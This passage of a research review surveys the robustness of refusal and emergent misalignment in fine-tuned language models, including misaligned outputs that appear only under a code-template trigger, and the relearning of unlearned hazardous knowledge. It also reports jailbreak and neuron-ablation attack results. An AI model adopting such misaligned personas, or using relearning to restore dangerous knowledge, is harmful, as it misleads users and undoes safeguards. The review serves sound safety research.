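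Some genuine backups exist. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, certain heads copy the name, and heads in later layers take over if those are missing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct errors that remain in the residual stream. If an early head fails to supply the name, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head can respond to it. They also note that heads that do some very basic jobs do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this as a general account.

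Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, could lead a model to develop backups. Lad and colleagues suspect it made GPT-2 more robust than Pythia. It can't be the only cause, though, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

A researcher can therefore correctly locate a behaviour in one layer when the model runs normally, yet find that the behaviour survives removing that layer. The backup is hard to find in advance because it may contribute nothing while the first component works, in which case ablating the backup alone changes nothing. Ranking components by the damage from ablating each one alone will place a component with a good backup too low and may miss the backup altogether.

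### Training refusal to have backups

Refusal does not seem to have reliable backups after standard safety training. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) point out that several features of a model's activations can contribute to refusal, yet losing just one can end it. They call such a model "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to unsafe answers, whereas a "fail-closed" model would keep refusing.

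To build one, they train a model in up to ten rounds. In each round, they identify a feature that refusal currently relies on, then train the model to refuse without that feature or any found in earlier rounds. A second training objective keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original's.

Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. On average, the share of successful attacks fell from about 28% to 1.6%. The best of four other defences reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it answered fewer harmless prompts (78%, compared with 88.5%).

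A comparison version of the training helps isolate the effect of redundancy. It withheld only the newest feature in each round, so the model could keep relying on the older ones. Both versions learned several features that could each trigger refusal alone. But when Coalson and Hong disabled all ten identified features in Llama-3-8B, the fully trained model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, and the comparison model to 97%. The model therefore needed to be able to refuse when other features failed, in addition to having many features.

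The 1% figure is not fully independent of the training, because the last round rewards the model for refusing under nearly the same condition as the test. The jailbreak results are better evidence, since the training did not use those attacks. In Gemma-2-2B, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against the full version as against the comparison version.

The training also helped against the removal of neurons associated with safety. Three of the four original models tested gave harmful answers to at least 85% of requests after removals that reduced their general accuracy by less than 8%. The trained models lost about 19% before reaching that point. This fits the "concentrated means fragile" inference as it applies to the loss of components. The training protected less well against some prompt attacks. Under another type of attack, outside the main comparison, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful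 answers more than 80% of the time.

The design did not consider layer position. The training withholds each feature at every layer at once, so the new features must differ in direction in activation space but could all occupy the same layers. Coalson and Hong did not compare refusal spread over many layers with refusal confined to a few. Their results support redundancy as a source of robustness, but don't show that it matters which layers contain the redundant parts.

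These tests changed prompts, activations or neurons, so they do not show how well the new refusals would withstand fine-tuning. Ablation leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so a backup can take over. Training on harmful examples penalises refusal whichever component produces it, so it can weaken the backups too, as in the two-weight model. Fine-tuning the full and comparison versions on the same harmful examples would show whether redundancy also helps against fine-tuning.

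## One layer, two degrees of stability: models trained on bad advice

In experiments with models trained on bad advice, researchers trained two different solutions to the same task at one layer and compared how stable they were. This comes close to directly testing whether a behaviour's layer determines its stability. If it did, the two solutions should be equally stable.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

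Fine-tuning a model on one harmful habit can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained to write insecure code and then produced, for example, claims that humans should be enslaved. The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that in the original experiments, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a wider set of 48 were.

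*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. The paper suggests that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the advice more likely. The paper suggests the character then affects answers on every subject. A feature at the middle layer of GPT-4o responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

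### A change at layer 24

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. For their main comparison, they trained only a small addition at layer 24, which took one of three forms: a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter or a rank-32 adapter.

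A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream. It needs one number per dimension of the stream, which is 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer model common in this research. A rank-1 adapter is slightly more flexible. It adds the product of two vectors, a and b, to a weight matrix W, so for an input x the output becomes:

new output = Wx + s(a · x)b

Here s is a fixed scale. The change always points along b, and a determines how large it is for each input. If W writes to the residual stream, the model adds some multiple of b to the stream at every token.

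Such a small change can affect every subject because about half of the layers come after layer 24, and all of them read the altered stream. Those layers already contain the computations that turn an internal state into advice, opinions or plans. The adapter doesn't have to supply harmful answers about money or politics itself if it can push the stream toward a state from which the later layers produce them.

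In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter. Results from adapters may not hold for other kinds of fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while training all the model's weights on the same data did not.

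### Teaching only the bad medical advice

Turner and colleagues first tried to make a model that was harmful only about medicine by mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad. Removing the general misalignment completely took twelve good examples for every bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

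They succeeded by adding a training penalty based on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on non-medical examples, so any change in behaviour outside medicine raised the loss. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Some models trained with a weaker penalty also seemed to have no general misalignment, but it appeared when the experimenters scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general solution too weakly for it to show in their answers. The comparison therefore used only models trained with a penalty strong enough that scaling up the weights did not reveal any general misalignment.

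The steering vectors are the most informative case. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the input is, so it can't be active only for medical questions. If one vector affects only medical answers and another affects answers on all topics, the later layers must respond differently to the two directions. Both vectors were added at layer 24, so the difference in breadth came from their direction and size.

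### Efficiency and stability

Turner and colleagues compared a general and a narrow solution for each of the three kinds of addition, all at layer 24. They report similar results with adapters in every layer, but that comparison doesn't hold location fixed in the same way.

Efficiency means reaching a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure it, the researchers scaled each trained solution by a range of factors and recorded its loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger size to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

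Stability means keeping a low loss under random disturbance. For a trained vector or matrix x, they added noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

With ε = 0.6, for example, the result is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y is as long as x, the disturbance changes the direction of the solution but not its size. For all three kinds of addition, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased.

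The two measures may not be independent. If the noise is scaled to the size of the solution, the narrow solutions may be less stable partly because they are larger and so receive more noise.

In a third test, they trained a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The steering vector and the adapters all turned into the general solution. This tests robustness to fine-tuning rather than to random changes in the weights, which the noise tests.

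The model's return to the general solution may follow from the experiment's design. The penalty had forced the model away from the solution that best fits the medical data, so we would expect it to return once the penalty was removed. When the experimenters added the penalty to a model with the general solution, it eventually learned the narrow one, so neither solution was stable under the other's training conditions. Training on the medical data alone still favours the general solution, which is notable because those data contain nothing about other subjects.

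Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also had trouble finding a narrow solution that fits equally well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they varied the learning schedule in search of one, but none of their strong runs had better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

A narrow stage can occur during ordinary training, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that in insecure-code runs that ended in emergent misalignment, models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before the misalignment appeared. Stopping early could therefore keep most of the narrow skill without the broad harm. This does not show that the narrow stage is stable, since misalignment appeared when training continued.

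The layer-24 comparison is good evidence that position alone does not determine stability. The solutions in each pair were in the same layer, had the same form and were trained on the same bad medical examples, but one was more stable. The comparison covers only small additions to one mid-sized model. It also doesn't show which solution would be harder to remove by training on good advice, because the experimenters did not test this.

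### Why the general solution may fit better

In the discussion of their post, Turner and colleagues suggest a possible reason for the difference in loss. A narrow model has to detect that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and the usual training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Suppose a general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5 on every training question. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.69. A narrow model also gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5 on 95% of the questions, but it misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001 on those. Its average loss is 0.95 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 6.91, or about 1.00. To match the general model's loss, it would have to raise the bad answer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.69 on the questions it classifies correctly.

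This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and malicious political opinions lie along a common direction. Nadaf found evidence that such a direction exists before the harmful training. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one saying the same words. Adding them to that model's activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

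### What happens at other layers

The choice of layer affects how much misalignment a small addition can cause. Turner and colleagues report that single-layer adapters and steering vectors worked best at layers 20–28 of 48. At layers 29–31, an adapter sometimes learned a narrow solution instead of a general one, but the model then gave little bad medical advice. Above layer 31, single rank-1 adapters no longer worked.

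*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Adding a vector at layers 22–25 caused the most misalignment of the four groups of layers tested, and adding one at higher layers caused almost none. Layers 22–25 are 0.34–0.39 of the way through the network, while the most effective layers in the 48-layer model are at 0.42–0.58, so an engineer could not directly reuse the most effective position from one model in the other.

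These comparisons don't show whether misalignment trained at layer 20 would outlast misalignment trained at layer 28.

Behaviours that sit in the same place in different models can also respond unequally to the same intervention. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different kinds of bad advice. In each copy, they found the five attention heads that moved the activations most toward misalignment. Three of the five were the same in every copy, and all the selected heads were in layers 17–22. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's five heads with those of the original model.

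| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The medical model kept more than half of its misalignment, while the other two kept about a quarter. The test used only nine prompts, so these shares are imprecise. Haseeb and Tahir caution that the layer they used for tracing may not be where the misalignment first arises.

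### Blocking one route through a layer

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by protecting part of one layer. They identified 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then trained the model on bad financial advice and penalised any movement of those features in the harmful direction. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. When they also froze layers 21–32, the reduction was similar, with almost no loss of coherence.

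Misalignment returned after more passes through the data, even when the layers above 20 were frozen. Patching in the original model's activations at layer 20 for each generated token removed it again, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. A new search found other layer-20 features that could steer the model toward misalignment, and blocking these too kept the rate lower. The new route was at layer 20 or earlier, in directions that the penalty did not cover, whereas the damage to refusal moved upward when Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

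The effect of an intervention at fixed layers also depends on when it is applied. Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout training on bad advice, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing them only after training, while the model wrote its answers, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. Removal during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the result was not a narrow solution.

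### How easily good data reverse it

The general solution is more stable than the narrow one in the tests at layer 24, but a small amount of training on good data can suppress it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps, although on a broader set of tests some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

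Corrective data don't have to match the data that did the harm. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using 12 combinations of subject and task, such as financial advice or medical summaries. Training on good examples from almost any one combination brought general misalignment close to zero.

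This recovery can look faster than it is. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

Later training on good data can also leave misalignment that standard questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the standard questions fell almost to zero. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, which resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

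The effect was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time with the Python template. The misaligned answers covered a broad range of subjects but appeared mainly with the template, a restriction the model learned without any penalty to enforce it.

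## Removing knowledge: a case where the choice of layers affected how lasting the change was

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as a private address or material that could help an attacker, which researchers call unlearning. In one set of experiments, forgotten facts came back less readily when researchers had edited the layers where the model retrieves facts than when they had edited components selected by causal tracing. This is some of the best evidence that where a change is made can affect how well it survives further training. But retraining quickly undid the effects of other methods that also edited early layers.

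### Hiding a fact and removing it

Unlearning methods usually need a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forget set less probable, and ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which instead pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a random vector and keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

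A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. A relearning test checks for this by briefly fine-tuning the model and measuring how much of the knowledge returns. But if the new training data include the missing facts, the model may be learning them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by using facts that cannot be worked out from one another. A model can't use the dates of other events to work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the remaining answers return, the model must have kept them.

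They count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer carry any information about it:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity gives no information about the other. If it is zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether the answer had been 1948 or 1949. In practice they measure a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. A high rate shows that unlearning had only hidden the facts. A low rate is less conclusive, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that retraining on some would not reveal the others.

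### Editing the layers that look a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared edits to different components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The comparison relies on a two-stage account of recall, similar to the one Meng and colleagues proposed, in which MLPs look up the athlete's sport and later components turn it into an answer.

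To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport. They selected the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2–7 of Gemma-7B and 2–8 of the other two models. For comparison, they also selected components with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. Both methods score a component by its effect on the final answer. Each selection contained the same number of weights. They then fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components.

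All the edits worked about equally well on the wording used in training. On multiple-choice questions, only the models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport with any regularity. For the relearning test, the experimenters retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after the causal-tracing edits, but only about 20% after the edits to the lookup layers.

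In a further experiment, they tried to make the model forget the sport of every basketball player.

| Components trained | Correct answers, original wording | Correct answers, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All components | 0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 27.9% |
| Selected by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% |
| Selected at random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

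The attribution-patching edit looked completely successful when tested with the original wording, but the model still retained most of the answers. Such leaks are common. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which unlearned models produced forgotten information when the experimenters rephrased or translated the question.

The table also shows that training every component did nearly as well as training the lookup MLPs. Both scores, 11.0% and 19.6%, are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Because "basketball" was the right answer for every player in this set, a model can score below chance by avoiding the word. The gap between the scores may have little to do with how much the two models know.

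The relearning result has a similar weakness. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues describe training all components, all MLPs or a random selection as "competitive" with the lookup edit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the components selected by causal tracing were a poor choice than that the lookup layers are uniquely good. The result also rests on one task. When they edited facts from CounterFact, no model relearned more than 7%, whichever components they had trained. When they edited all the players of one sport, every model relearned everything, because relearning the answer for half the players reveals it for the rest.

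### Why a blocked read-out can reopen

The proposed explanation is that a late edit blocks one way of reading the fact but leaves the fact itself in the residual stream. A question in another format may reach it by a different route, and retraining may repair the original one. A small invented model shows how:

score for athlete i = a × s(i)

Here s(i) is what the lookup layers write for athlete i, and a is how strongly the later layers read it. Every s(i) and a start at 1. Suppose one edit sets a to 0 and another sets every s(i) to 0. Either edit brings all the scores to 0, but retraining on athlete 1 has a different effect after each.

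If retraining on athlete 1 starts with a at 0, a small change to s(1) has no effect on the score, a × s(i), so gradient descent raises only a. Because every athlete shares a, this also restores athlete 2's sport. If retraining starts with every s(i) at 0 instead, changing a has no effect, so gradient descent raises only s(1) and athlete 2's sport stays lost. Multiple-choice questions might use a separate read-out, b × s(i), which still works when a is 0 but fails when s(i) is 0.

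Deeb and Roger built a real model with this structure. They froze the second half of the layers and trained the first half on random birth years for invented people, until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birth years, which lowered accuracy on those to 35%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birth years brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31% at most, so the facts must have survived in the earlier layers.

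Guo and colleagues' probe results support the same conclusion. After the causal-tracing edits, probes could still read the original sport from some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After the lookup edits, they mostly read the new sport. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because editing a layer can't change what earlier layers compute.

But causal tracing also selected some earlier components. For 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs, while attribution patching selected 9%. An edit can cover part of the lookup stage and still leave enough of it intact to supply the fact.

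### Early edits that retraining undid

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses RMU to train layers 5, 6 and 7, which are in the range where Guo and colleagues found the lookup of sports in Llama-3-8B. If editing early layers were enough to make a change last, RMU's effects should last.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, training on incorrect answers, and a form of gradient ascent, mainly in Llama 3 8B. For facts that the model learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. When they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still recovered much of the forgotten set.

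RMU may train layers other than the ones that look up these facts, or it may change the right layers in the wrong way. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning mainly moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along the few dominant directions that account for most of their variation. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the movement along these directions, but much less of the movement along minor ones.

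Their theory approximates the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k as:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ(k)² T)

Here σ(k)² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% of the change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

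Xiao and colleagues therefore tried to confine unlearning to the minor directions. They used an existing technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates, and a new one, MCU, which removes them from the activations used in the training objective. They applied the two techniques to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to point away from their original directions. The table gives accuracy on computer-security questions. The original model scored 57.6%.

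| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination kept most of the forgetting and barely reduced general ability. MCU did little without CIR, so the new technique does not account for all of the gains. They came from changing the directions of the edit, and a layer number does not describe those directions.

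Studies that compare layers directly also disagree about which ones are best for unlearning.

| Study | Layers that worked best | What the comparison measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) | Layer 3 of 26, with weaker effects higher up | Immediate forgetting |
| *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) | Middle to late, especially layer 32 | Relearning, privacy and general ability |
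| *KUDA* (2026) | Layers whose MLPs store the knowledge; deeper was not better in itself | Forgetting and general ability |
| *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) | Middle to late; early layers alone did worst | Forgetting and general ability |
| *TULIP* (2026) | Different layers for different inputs | Forgetting and general ability |

Only *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* measured relearning in this comparison, and it found better results with layers near the output. This need not contradict the lookup result, because the study varied which layer's activations the training objective used. An objective applied at layer 32 can also change weights in the layers below, so the best layer for the objective may not be the one that contains the important weights.

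### Facts stored in known weights

Researchers rarely know where a model stores a fact, so they can't check whether an edit changed the right weights. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people. Training on each group of people could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, spread across every layer except the last two.

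Boglioni and colleagues then measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights that held the details to be forgotten, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516. One of them, AlphaEdit, changed only layers 4–8, so it could not have reached most of the relevant weights. When the researchers gave a simple gradient method the true locations and let it change only those weights, it scored about 0.91.

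Finally, they fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people and asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times. The edit with the true locations leaked the fewest email addresses. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another method, MemFlex, had reduced recall of the addresses to the same 1.6% but leaked more of them after fine-tuning, so the difference was not just in how much each method had removed at first. Changing the right weights helped here but was not always necessary. For phone and driving-licence numbers, a third method, SimNPO, resisted leaking as well as the edit with the true locations, although its changes were hardly better targeted than chance.

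In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues also control where a model stores knowledge so that they can delete it later. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and let text on the unwanted subject update only those. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, undoing the removal of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. An earlier version of this approach, *Gradient Routing* (2024), reserved neurons in only the first eight layers of one of its models. Shilov and colleagues report that their method, which covers all layers and also blocks updates differently, keeps unwanted knowledge out of the remaining weights more effectively.

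The evidence supports only the narrower claim that an edit tends to last when it reaches the source of the knowledge and leaves the model no other way to retrieve it. Early layers were a useful guide to the source of the sports facts but would have been a poor one in the OLMo models, where the source was spread over nearly the whole network.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can also keep a model from learning the knowledge in the first place, which doesn't require choosing layers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the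 missing material. According to the paper, a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards.

The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble the activations for hazardous text. The adapters were at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so the edit extended through most of the network, but fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Editing many layers is therefore not enough to make the change last if the knowledge stays in the weights.

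Filtering didn't stop the models from using the missing information when a prompt supplied it. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were both retrained and given the information. A filtered model can also lack dangerous knowledge without having any tendency to refuse.

A model can match the outputs of one that never learned something and still retain the knowledge itself. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data, and a few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. The removal lasted much better when they first unlearned the material and then trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the result. The new model learned the wanted behaviour without inheriting the old weights. They also developed a version that needs less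 compute, in which they add noise to a copy of the unlearned model and train that copy instead of a new model.

The newest results suggest that a model can be made harder to teach some material than a model that has never seen it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and used some of it for gradient ascent, taking one ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to reach the medical-text loss of an unfiltered model.

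| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppression raised the amount of retraining needed about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, with little effect on general text. But that amount is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

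Measured durability also depends heavily on the test. The effect of filtering alone lasted for only 0.12 million tokens of retraining in the 224-million-parameter model here, but for at least 85 million in the similar-sized Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues trained. The subjects, training data and retraining procedures differed, so only comparisons within each study are informative.

Filtering alone had already removed most of the relevant text, so suppression did more than keep out a source of medical knowledge. It seems to have left the weights in a state from which medicine was harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi varied when suppression began, not which layers it changed, and starting later made the knowledge harder to acquire. In the 521-million-parameter model, suppression from the first step gave about 85% as much resistance as starting 60% of the way through training, and it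 did less damage to performance on general and biology questions.
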